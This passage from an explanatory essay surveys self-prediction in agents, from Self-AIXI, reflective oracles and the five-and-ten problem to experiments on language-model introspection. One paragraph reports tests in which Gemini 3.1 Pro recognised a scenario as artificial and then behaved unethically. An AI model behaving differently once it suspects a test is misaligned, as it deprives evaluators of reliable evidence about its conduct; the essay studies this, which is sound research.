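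Wyeth argues that the condition nearly assumes the conclusion. In an example he credits to a researcher called Diffractor, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, so its best plan is to jump in and swim, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If it isn't sure which it would do, it may stay on the beach forever and never find out that it would have swum. To rule this out, the condition has to assume that the agent knows it would swim, even though it has never jumped.

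The professor could get stuck in the same way. If he used Self-AIXI's rule at his desk as well as when answering editors, he would write every review he accepted, because writing would be worth more than not writing. But if he initially gave himself a 20% chance of finishing, accepting would seem worth −2 and he would decline. He wouldn't learn from declining whether he would have finished, so he could go on for years turning down reviews that he would have written.

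AIXI has the opposite weakness. It assumes it will follow its plan, so it would jump in, but the same assumption makes the robot go back into the radiation. Wyeth suspects that this trade-off can't be avoided. He tried to prove that an agent does nearly as well as possible if it starts out almost certain that it will keep choosing by the same rule, but he has since marked the proof as broken.

Neither design can be built exactly, so Catt and colleagues compared an approximation of Self-AIXI with one of AIXI in five environments. The self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in two. This suggests that predicting oneself can replace some planning, but it doesn't test the convergence theorem, which concerns the exact agents.

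### Agents that appear among their own hypotheses

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the world. Percepts change only its weights on environments, and actions change only its weights on policies. An agent that Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI models itself more directly as part of its world. It treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and predicts all of it with one mixture of programs. It still plans ahead like AIXI, but it treats its own actions as evidence about which program is producing the whole sequence.

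Joint AIXI's predictor can fail even in a world where each percept copies the action just taken, so that an agent that does 1 sees 1 and an agent that does 0 sees 0. For some sequences of actions, its mixture never settles on predicting the copy. These sequences are not computable, so no program in the mixture generates the whole history of actions and percepts, even though the rule for the percepts is trivial.

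It helps if the agent rescales the mixture's probabilities to add up to one. They can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. With rescaling, the agent's predictor learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Nobody knows whether rescaling also works for environments that involve chance, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome actions.

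The underlying problem is that these agents are more complex than any of the hypotheses they consider. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed reflective oracles as a solution. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probability that a program will produce a given output, even when that program consults the same oracle.

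A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction in the last section's diagonal argument because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold, so the oracle has made no mistake. The agent can therefore predict the probabilities of its actions correctly without being able to say which action it will take.

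An agent with a reflective oracle can take as its hypotheses all programs that use the oracle, including itself. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) use this to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best strategies for agents who are uncertain which members of the class they face. They also apply the construction to self-prediction and obtain an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Catt and colleagues had assumed that P contains Self-AIXI's policy without giving an example of such a P, and this construction provides one.

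The construction is also limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answer. This is much weaker than being able to compute the answer, because the program provides no way to know how close its current guess is.

Whether an agent keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment matters less if it uses a reflective oracle. Wyeth shows that, in that case, separate mixtures and a joint mixture assign every history the same probability, up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can gradually learn that it is part of the world, and an agent with joint beliefs can learn that it isn't. He favours an agent that has joint beliefs, uses a reflective oracle and optimises only its next action. Such an agent could learn that it misbehaves in radioactive rooms, because it predicts its own actions there instead of planning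 them.

### Playing against a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops joint beliefs into a theory of how agents interact. Each hypothesis is a universe that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The mixture of universes, ρ, contains a self-model ρ(a|h), which predicts the next action, and an environment model ρ(e|h,a), which predicts the next percept. The agent updates its weights on universes after its own actions as well as its percepts, so its actions can change what it expects of others.

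They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose an agent thinks the copy will cooperate with probability c, whatever the agent itself does. Cooperating is then worth 2c and defecting is worth 3c + (1 − c) = 2c + 1, so defecting is always better by one point.

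Now suppose the agent thinks the copy will make the same choice it does with probability q. Cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better if q is above three quarters. For an exact copy that runs the same procedure, q is 1, so cooperating earns 2 points, defecting earns 1, and the agent cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent gains nothing from predicting its own conduct if it treats its policy and its environment as independent when weighting possible universes. It chooses just as an ordinary agent would. They measure the dependence between policy and environment as mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. If an agent gives equal weight to a universe where both players cooperate and one where both defect, its own policy reveals one bit about its opponent.

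They also show that any agent that favours universes with short descriptions will have some dependence of this kind. Describing a universe with two copies of a program takes little more space than describing a universe with one, because the description can specify the program once and use it twice. The professor's rule was shorter than his table for the same reason, but here the regularity is between agents.

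The agent cooperates because of its decision theory, not its self-model. Meulemans and colleagues based their agents on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that is the strongest evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes, and since cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate, a causal agent would defect even if it predicted itself perfectly. Their ideal agent, which plans over the whole future, ignores ρ(a|h) when it plans. If its hypotheses include the true universe, ρ(a|h) becomes accurate in the long run, but it reflects the agent's choices without influencing them. They also describe agents that, like Self-AIXI, plan only a few steps ahead and use the self-model to predict what they will do after that.

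The general theorems show that agents whose hypotheses include the true universe end up responding almost optimally to their own beliefs. Whether this leads to cooperation depends on those beliefs, so the theorems do not guarantee it either.

### From ideal agents to short self-models

A compressed self-model violates the main assumptions of these theorems. The agent has limited time and memory, and the model by definition gets some cases wrong, so the hypotheses it can express do not include the agent's true policy.

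Catt and colleagues say that Self-AIXI would still perform well if P contained a policy close enough to the best one, but they leave the mathematics for later work. One of their inequalities indicates how close it would have to be. If changing a single action would improve on a policy by less than β on average, and the policy is also sensible off-policy, its total shortfall is less than β/(1 − γ(1 + α)), where 1 + α is the ratio in the sensible off-policy condition. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.05, this is about 18β. In the convergence proof, β shrinks to zero as the self-model improves. If the self-model always makes some mistakes, β might settle at 0.01 instead. The inequality would then allow a lasting loss of up to 0.18, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. The actual loss could be much smaller, as it was for the professor, whose mistakes about one review didn't spread to the next.

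Limited computation is a harder problem. A commenter on *World-models containing self-models* notes that a reflective oracle lets a weak agent look up the probabilities of a much cleverer agent's actions, but doesn't explain how a limited agent could compute them. The author replies that an agent modelling itself only has to predict something as clever as itself. This is easier, but the agent still has to predict a long computation with a short one. Wyeth, an AIXI enthusiast, no longer thinks the theory can directly explain how agents should use limited computing resources, though he thinks studying approximations might help.

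In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) starts from agents with limited resources. Such an agent can't simulate what it would do with more computing power, because the simulation would need the power it lacks. He proposes that the agent work out how much value followed each of its past actions, fit a model to those results, and use the model to estimate the value of the next action. He argues that this isn't circular, because an agent with limited history and resources only ever learns an approximate model of itself.

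Predicting from a record of past conduct avoids the endless regress of an agent simulating itself simulating itself. If the professor accepted ten invitations and finished three, accepting earned him (3 × 10 − 7 × 5)/10 = −0.5 points on average, and he can decline the eleventh without imagining how he will deliberate later. But Hibbard does not guarantee that such a model will become accurate, and the record may be out of date if the professor has changed.

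The ideal agents also lack the professor's weakness. Self-AIXI takes whatever action seems best when the time comes, so it mispredicts its own actions only while it is still learning. The professor accepts a review, knowing that he should write it, and then doesn't write it. The closest case in the theory is the robot in the radioactive room, whose actions go wrong for reasons outside its planning. The professor can likewise treat his procrastination as something outside his planning, and avoid long deadlines as the robot should avoid radiation.

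If he does, he will have the same problem as the swimmer, because he will stop collecting evidence about whether he has improved. A lower-stakes test would help. Suppose an editor has a substitute ready, so that he loses 1 point instead of 5 if he fails to finish. Accepting is then worth 11p − 1. A professor who gives himself a 20% chance of finishing should accept, because he gains 1.2 points on average and also finds out whether he writes the review.

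## Self-predictions that make themselves true or false

So far we have assumed that the professor's prediction does not affect his chance of finishing a review. But a reviewer who expects to fail may put off starting because the effort seems wasted, and one who expects to succeed may clear a week for the job. A self-model that affects conduct in this way helps make its own predictions true.

Let q be the professor's estimate of the chance that he will finish a review if he accepts it, and let f(q) be his actual chance of finishing when he holds that estimate. A fixed point is a self-prediction that comes out true when he holds it and acts on it, so that f(q) = q. Suppose that

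$$f(q)=0.1+0.8\,\frac{q^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2}$$

He finishes 10% of the time if he is sure he will fail, and 90% of the time if he is sure he will succeed. To find the fixed points, we can write q as 0.5 + x. The right-hand side then becomes 0.5 + 0.8x/(0.5 + 2x²), which equals q if x = 0 or if 0.5 + 2x² = 0.8, which gives x ≈ ±0.39. The three fixed points are therefore q = 0.5, q ≈ 0.11 and q ≈ 0.89.

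| What he predicts | How often he would finish | Value of accepting | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 11% | −3.3 | Declines |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | Accepts |
| 89% | 89% | 8.3 | Accepts |

The middle one is unstable. If he predicts 60%, he finishes 65% of his reviews. If he then revises his estimate to 65%, he finishes 72%, and further revisions take him towards 89%. If he predicts 40%, he finishes 35%, and if he revises his estimate to 35%, he finishes 28%. Once he revises it to 28%, he stops accepting reviews, because accepting one is only worthwhile if his chance of finishing it is above one third. His estimate then stays at 28%, although he would finish only 20%, because he gets no new evidence to correct it.

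A professor who starts at 11% declines too, but his estimate is correct. The low-stakes test from the last section, in which he loses only 1 point if he fails, wouldn't help him much. It is still just worth taking at 11%, but he would finish 11% of such reviews and conclude that his estimate was right.

He can't use accuracy to choose between predicting 11% and 89%, since each prediction is true when he believes it. The average squared error of his predictions, a finer measure of accuracy, is also the same in both cases, at 0.10. But he gains 8.3 points per invitation at 89% and nothing at 11%.

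If he knew f, he could start believing 89% with good reason, because he would know that the new belief would be true. But his records all come from a time when he expected to fail, and they fit equally well with a rate that stays at 11% whatever he believes. If the rate did stay at 11% and he talked himself into believing 89%, he would accept every invitation and lose 3.3 points each time. He needs evidence about how his conduct changes with his expectations, and a record of his conduct alone may not contain it.

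Someone else could also choose between the fixed points for him. As *Embedded Agency* points out, a predictor that tells you its predictions can control you by choosing which self-consistent prediction to tell you. If the professor trusts his editor, she can get a review by telling him he is 89% likely to write it, or a refusal by telling him 11%, and either prediction would be accurate. But her power depends on how he responds to predictions, which he may be able to change in advance.

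### Predictions that defeat themselves

Confidence can also make a reviewer careless. Suppose another professor starts late when he feels sure of finishing and early when he is worried, so that f(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q. If he predicts 90%, he finishes 18%. If he then revises his prediction to 18%, he finishes 76%. As he keeps revising, his predictions swing less and settle at 50%, the only fixed point. If his reaction were slightly stronger, with f(q) = 1 − q, his predictions would alternate between 90% and 10% forever.

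If f has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point. Since f(q) is a probability, f(q) − q can't be negative when q is 0 or positive when q is 1, so it must be zero for some q from 0 to 1. A jump can remove the fixed point. For example, if a reviewer always finishes when he puts his chances of finishing below 50% and never finishes otherwise, every estimate he could make is badly wrong, as with the contrary agent in the diagonal argument.

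*Embedded Agency* compares this to mapping a road while its builders look at the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Game theory handles such cases with randomness. Two players of rock-paper-scissors can't both predict each other's moves and win, but each can correctly predict that the other plays each move a third of the time. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even one that uses no randomness, and even with full information about the agent and its situation. The example of the contrary reviewer supports this claim only where he learns the prediction before he acts.

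### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but it takes the $5 because of what it can prove about itself.

The agent knows its own program and knows that it gets whichever bill it takes. Before choosing, it searches for proofs about what would follow from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

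The agent fails because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. According to the theorem, if you can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, then you can prove the statement itself.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
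5. A proof of P would therefore make P true.
6. The agent can prove step 5, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.

If the agent has enough time to search, it finds the proof and takes the $5. Its logic contains no error, but P is true only because the agent acts on it.

This differs from the professor's 11%. If he accepted a review with that expectation, the result would confirm it. The agent would see its mistake at once if it ever took the $10, but it never does, so more thinking or experience won't correct the mistake.

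This problem can arise even if the agent isn't built to take the $10 by default and the $5 in response to a proof. A fairer design searches for any proof about what the actions lead to, shortest first, and takes the action that the first proof it finds shows to be better. In this simple world, it finds the sensible proof first and takes the $10. But in a more complicated world with the same payoffs, the sensible proof would be longer while the misleading one would stay about the same length, so the agent would find the misleading proof first.

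Programs that read each other's code can end up in similar loops. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates unless it finds a proof, within some length limit, that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other if the limit is large enough, even though they cooperate by default. Each copy defects if it finds a proof that the other will, so a proof of defection would make defection happen, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. A stricter program, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, cooperates with its copy for the same reason. For both programs, mutual cooperation and mutual defection look equally self-consistent at first, and the outcome depends on which one the program tries to prove.

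### Uncertainty and forced exploration

One proposed remedy is to make sure the agent is never certain what it will do. This at least prevents a division by zero. Agents often value an action by what they expect to happen given that they take it, and calculating this involves dividing by the probability they assign to the action.

But a little uncertainty may not give an agent sensible expectations. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can find the same misleading proof within that 95%. *Embedded Agency* also describes an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would probably behave disastrously in other ways. It therefore expects going right to be a disaster and keeps going left, even if the path on the right is better.

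Another remedy is to force the agent to take each action occasionally, so that it learns from experience what each one leads to. The agent must not be able to predict when this will happen, or it might treat forced trials as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to arrange this is a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it gets too sure of its next one.

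With forced exploration, the agent would quickly learn to take the $10, but it would sometimes have to do things it has good reason to think are bad. *Embedded Agency* illustrates a subtler problem using the example of a man applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read his character perfectly. He might gain from a single unpredictable theft, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. He would then learn the wrong lesson about a policy of stealing, which would lose him the job.

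AIXI and Self-AIXI avoid the five-and-ten problem because they treat their next action as a free choice rather than inferring it from their own program. *Embedded Agency* describes the general problem as unsolved. People take the $10 without difficulty, but nobody has fully explained how.

### Can an agent predict a choice it is still making?

Some philosophers would say the five-and-ten agent's first mistake is to have any opinion about what it will choose. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people should not assign probabilities to their own present options. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a similar view with an argument about bets.

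Suppose the professor would rather accept an invitation than decline it, and someone offers to sell him a ticket worth 10 points if he accepts.

1. He now has four options, because he can accept or decline, with or without the ticket.
2. At any price up to 10 points, he can do no better than buy the ticket and accept.
3. If the highest price he would pay shows how likely he thinks the event is, he is certain that he will accept.
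4. An agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility.
5. So declining is not one of his options.

This reasoning would eliminate every option except the best ones from every choice, leaving principles of rational choice nothing to rule out. Levi therefore concludes that agents should not assign probabilities to the options they are deliberating about. He doesn't say that doing so is contradictory in itself, but an agent couldn't use these probabilities to calculate expected values, and Levi and Spohn think that this would make them useless in deliberation.

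The thesis covers only the options an agent is choosing between now. Levi accepts that people can assign probabilities to acts they aren't currently deliberating about. When the professor answers an editor, he needs to know how likely he would be to finish the review, which depends on his later choices. Levi's argument therefore does not apply to the most common use of a compressed self-model.

Wlodek Rabinowicz rejected the third step in 2002. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes his argument that if offering a bet changes the chance of the event, the price someone would pay for the bet no longer shows how likely they thought the event was. Levi replied that an agent who considers the bet separately from the choice is not deliberating. This seems to concede much of Rabinowicz's point, because if a deliberating agent can't separate the two, it is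 hard to see why the price should measure a belief.

James Joyce, another critic whom Liu and Price discuss, agrees that an act's probability should never affect how valuable the act seems, so "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thinks the betting argument shows only that such probabilities are hard to measure, and that we need them to explain how decisions cause actions. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, goes further and suggests many theoretical uses for them. He warns that if Levi were right, a rational person's probabilities would have gaps whenever that person deliberated, which would cause problems for standard accounts of how to reason with probabilities.

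Self-AIXI, for example, needs to predict its own actions to learn from them which policy it is following, but it doesn't use the probability it gives to its next action to calculate that action's value.

Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 theory defines degrees of belief through betting, held that a person choosing whether to act isn't trying to discover whether they will, because they can make it true or false. Joyce describes the same process as a belief that strengthens as the person makes up their mind. Liu and Price also imagine a man with a phone assistant that predicts his choices from his past behaviour. If we count the man and his phone as a single agent, that agent clearly assigns probabilities to its present options. A self-model could be an internal version of the phone assistant. For the questions here, it matters less whether the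 part that deliberates can also hold those probabilities *as beliefs*.

### Being certain and still having to decide

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, rejects the separate worry that predicting your choice might stop you from really making it. In one of her examples, you pay neuroscientists to make sure you decide to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning you lose your resolve and decide to stay on the couch. You remain confident that they will change your mind, and at 7:30 you think you may as well go. You still had to make the decision, even though you were certain of it beforehand.

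She distinguishes what is certain from what your decisions can't affect. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever you do, the outcome is uncertain, but you have nothing to decide. With the walk, the outcome is certain but still depends on your decision. This challenges Levi's fourth step, because it suggests that something can be an option as long as it depends on your decision, even if you don't think you might choose it.

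Self-prediction is harder to handle when a resolution is difficult to keep. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova discusses a case from Berislav Marušić in which someone considers training for a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Her friend trains reliably but has a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on each of them running. But Vavova argues that the first runner would be wrong to treat giving up like the outcome of a lottery, because whether she gives up is up to her. If she treats it as outside her control, she may ensure that she fails.

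As with the professor's low fixed point, the runner's 30% records what she did while she had certain expectations of herself, and it may not hold if those change. That doesn't mean she should ignore it. Vavova thinks such statistics should affect how people pursue a goal. For example, a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange support and avoid starting in a stressful month. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a blanket ban on using self-predictions in deliberation, but argues that the standards a fully rational and strong-willed person would follow still matter somewhat for the rest of us.

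### Intentions as beliefs

David Velleman has argued that an intention is a belief about what you will do that makes itself true. On his view, people want to understand what they are doing, so once they expect to do something, they have a motive to do it. This gives them what he calls epistemic freedom. Suppose you know that you will go to the party if you believe you will go, and stay at home if you believe you will stay at home. You can adopt either belief without going against the evidence, because whichever you adopt will turn out to be true.

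Joyce uses this idea to describe deliberation. As you consider whether to go, your confidence that you will decide to go rises or falls with how good going looks, and you have decided once you are certain. On most subjects, becoming more confident of something because it looks good would be wishful thinking, but here your growing confidence is itself evidence that you will decide to go.

The extent of this freedom depends on the function f. For the professor's reply to the editor, f(q) may be close to q everywhere, because if he is sure he is about to type "yes", he almost certainly will. For finishing the review six weeks later, only three estimates match the probability that results from holding them. If he is certain he will finish, he is overconfident, because he will then finish only 90% of the time. He has some freedom in what to believe about himself, but much less than Velleman's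 simplest cases suggest.

Michael Bratman objects that people can intend to do things without believing that they will. In his best-known example, from 1987, a man seems to intend to stop at a bookstore on his way home. He has no settled belief that he will stop, because he knows he is absent-minded and tends to go on automatic pilot once he is on his bicycle.

A defender of Velleman could reply that the man has only a goal, because a real intention requires more confidence. But the professor doubts he will finish the review, so something other than a belief that he will must keep him working on it. Whether or not we call this an intention, it guides his conduct while his self-model predicts failure. Bratman's objection therefore seems right for long and difficult projects, even if Velleman is right about raising an arm.

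### Goals as predictions about oneself

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an online essay, applies a similar idea to large language models (LLMs). It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the agent believes it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because believing it makes the arm move. A goal is an event that the agent thinks is probable and that depends on its own actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because it doesn't depend on the agent, and "I will freeze" isn't one because the agent thinks it unlikely.

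An agent is also more likely to be hydrated if it believes it will be, so the first definition would count being hydrated as an action too. To separate actions from their results, the essay limits actions to the smallest set of such beliefs that contains everything the agent has learned about how its beliefs move its body, or whatever else it acts through.

This proposal is attractive because it defines goals without a separate list of what the agent values. A language model is already a predictor, so perhaps it acts by predicting what it will do and then doing it. The essay cites tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, often identified a scenario as artificial in its reasoning and then behaved unethically anyway. The essay suggests that the model was continuing the most coherent story. That could be right, but a model with stable goals might behave the same way if it treated the scenario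 as fiction with nothing at stake.

The main objection to the proposal is that it uses a single state as both a belief and a goal. A belief should change when the evidence goes against it, but a goal should often stay the same and make the agent try harder. If a thermostat's heater breaks, a good prediction of the room's temperature falls while the set point stays at 20 degrees, and a single state can't do both. Hieronymi's distinction between prediction and decision raises the same problem, because evidence settles a prediction, while a decision rests on reasons for acting.

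The definitions misdescribe a nervous speaker. His belief that he will stammer makes him more likely to stammer, so it seems to count as an action. He also thinks he will probably spoil his speech, and whether he does depends on how he speaks, so spoiling it seems to be his goal, even though he fears this outcome. To describe him properly, we have to add what he wants, or at least which of his predictions he is trying to make come true.

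The essay describes a problem that long-term goals pose for its definition. A young athlete who hopes for an Olympic medal doesn't think she will probably win one, so the definition doesn't count it as a goal. The essay suggests that she has a built-in bias towards "I will win a medal", strong enough that her beliefs about diet and training adjust to fit it. But a belief that stays fixed against the evidence while everything else adjusts to it functions as a set point.

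People may have some states like this. *On Goal-Models*, another online essay, suggests that people maintain their identities by choosing plans that fit them and by avoiding evidence that might disprove them. A professor who thinks of himself as reliable can make this self-model true by finishing his reviews. If he avoids counting the unfinished ones, he only makes the error harder to find.

### Planning around a weaker self

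An agent can also choose badly because it underestimates how well it will choose later. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) call one version of this "predictor-policy incoherence". It arises when developers train a model to predict what various players do, then turn it into a player by asking it what a player who goes on to win would do next.

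One illustration is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Playing three diamonds guarantees a win, so it is the best strategy. Opening with a heart gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the player chooses later, and every other sequence loses.

Among players who choose at random, half open with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play two more, so one player in eight wins this way. The other half open with a heart, and half of those win, which is one player in four overall. Two thirds of the winners therefore opened with a heart. A perfect predictor trained on these players, when asked what a winner does first, gives the heart a probability of two thirds, and a player that follows its predictions wins only two games in three.

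The predictor is right about the random players, but its predictions are a poor guide to its own play. If it opened with a diamond, it would then predict that winners always play another. It avoids the opening diamond because *random* players usually waste it. A larger model or more data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the predictions are already perfect.

Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on its own games. After one retraining, it opens with a diamond half the time, because its own games contain no wasted diamonds. After two more, it does so four fifths of the time and wins nine games in ten. They prove that repeated retraining leads to optimal play in any game with a fixed number of rounds and finitely many situations and moves, provided that the first model gives every move a nonzero probability.

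That condition matters because a model that always opened with a heart would win half its games, and all of those wins would begin with a heart. Retraining would therefore leave it unchanged, which makes "I open with a heart" a fixed point too. As with the swimmer who stays on the beach, there would be no evidence of how well it would have played after the other choice.

They also trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, had it play as a winner would, and retrained it twice on its own games. Counting a draw as half a win, its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first, and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it went second. But their measure of incoherence fell after the first retraining and rose after the second, ending slightly above its starting value when the network went first. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees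 a fall only in the long run. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the network no longer planning around a weaker player, since practice on better games could have raised its score anyway.

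## Testing whether an agent's self-model is accurate and about itself

Suppose the professor warns his editor that he probably won't finish a review, and he turns out to be right. This is weak evidence that he knows anything about himself in particular, because he may only be applying a belief about academics in general or repeating what a colleague told him. He may also have inferred it from the half-empty page on his desk, which the editor could have done too.

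Each explanation needs its own control. If the academic is relying on general knowledge, his answer about academics in general will predict his conduct as well as his answer about himself. If he is reading his own output, another reader of the same page will predict his conduct equally well, and his own predictions will be worse if the editor asks before he has written anything. If he is repeating a stored remark, his answer will stay the same when his habits change. Researchers have used all three controls on language models, though rarely in the same experiment.

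### Reading the answer off the page

A language model's temperature controls how randomly it picks the next word. At zero the model picks the most likely word, and at high values it often picks unlikely ones. In 2025, Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a modest form of introspection, because the temperature had affected the sentence, which had in turn affected the answer.

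*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* objects that this is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can then say correctly whether he has a fever, but so could anyone else who looked at the thermometer. The paper's own definition therefore requires privileged access.

Its experiments used four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google. In one, the researchers varied both the temperature and the instructions, which asked for a factual, plain or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each combination of instruction and subject three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In the other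 experiment, each model judged the temperature used to generate its own sentences and other models' sentences, and did no better than chance on either.

The experiments show how easily a self-report can reflect the text rather than the state that produced it. But a network's failure to report the temperature setting is weak evidence about whether it represents its own tendencies. The system applies temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so there is no particular reason for the network to represent it.

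### Traits that nobody described to the model

A model could also answer correctly by repeating a description of its tendency from its training data. Betley and colleagues prevented this by training models into a tendency without describing it. Besides using the insecure code mentioned earlier, they fine-tuned models to make risky decisions. Lindsey reports that such a model answered "risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries.

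He also describes a stronger version by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights. A model might have to give a flat's size twice the weight of its price. The models then reported their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, so they couldn't have read the answer off their own output. Random weights are also a good control because general knowledge about AI systems wouldn't reveal them.

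A model might still be describing its training examples instead of itself. If it was trained on many risky decisions, "risk-seeking" accurately describes both the examples and its own conduct, unless the training failed to produce the behaviour it demonstrated. Wang and colleagues taught a model the risky tendency through a steering pattern alone, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The model still described itself correctly, which makes this explanation less likely. The result fits the study of minimal conditions mentioned earlier, where a single steering pattern was also enough to produce the behaviour.

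Lindsey thinks Wang's result points, at least in part, to an introspective mechanism. A more modest possibility is that a pattern representing risk could push a model towards risky choices and, separately, towards the word "risky". The model's self-description would then be true because it shares a cause with the behaviour, even though the model had not represented any tendency of its own.

### A model against an outsider with the same records

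Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested in *Looking Inward* whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider who has studied that behaviour. They gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as whether the number would be even, what the second letter would be, or whether the answer would favour making money. They didn't ask for the answer itself because the model could then have ignored the hypothetical and just answered the prompt. The model had to predict without first writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the prompt alone in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction.

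Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of tasks and tested it on six other sets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Any model trained on the records might have improved that much, so the researchers also trained other models on them. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. A difference in general ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More records would probably not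 have let GPT-4o match Llama's self-predictions, since its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, the advantage in self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

The trained models also gave sensible probabilities for their own behaviour. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". On a task of this kind, self-prediction training cut the average error in Llama's probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3. The training examples recorded only the most likely answer each time, so they contained no direct information about how often the model would give other answers.

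Binder and colleagues tested whether the models were repeating stored facts by changing GPT-4o's behaviour after its self-prediction training. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it any more questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The accuracy is modest, but a model repeating a memorised description would have predicted the old behaviour more often than the new.

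"Looking Inward" suggests that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount", a model could work out internally that it would say "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the models' predictions changed along with their behaviour, because the same network simulates the answer and gives it. It would also explain why they could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, which would require simulating a long text, and why training them to predict their own behaviour did not consistently help on less similar tests of self-knowledge.

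In earlier work that Lindsey summarises, Siyuan Song and colleagues objected that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. When they allowed for this, they found no extra advantage for self-prediction. The objection applies to the cross-prediction experiment because GPT-4o and Llama are quite different. A model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama's behaviour almost as well as Llama did.

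If the advantage comes from simulation, it doesn't show that the models have compressed self-models. The professor could predict his reply to an email by imagining that he has just received it and noticing what he is inclined to write. He would be using his policy itself, without a summary of it. His prediction might be excellent even if he had no idea how many such requests he accepts in a year.

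### Reports about the present moment

Lindsey makes a related distinction. He calls a statement of the form "if someone asked me X, I would answer Y" self-modelling or self-simulation, and would reserve "introspection" for access to one's own internal states. He interprets the cross-prediction results as showing that models have special access to the abstractions they have learned, without explicit awareness of how they process something.

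His own injection experiments, described earlier, test this second ability. The models usually failed, but the controls make the successes hard to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect a "thought" in 100 trials in which he added nothing. He also checked whether the patterns just made the model agree more. When he added them while it answered unrelated questions to which it would normally say no, it still said no.

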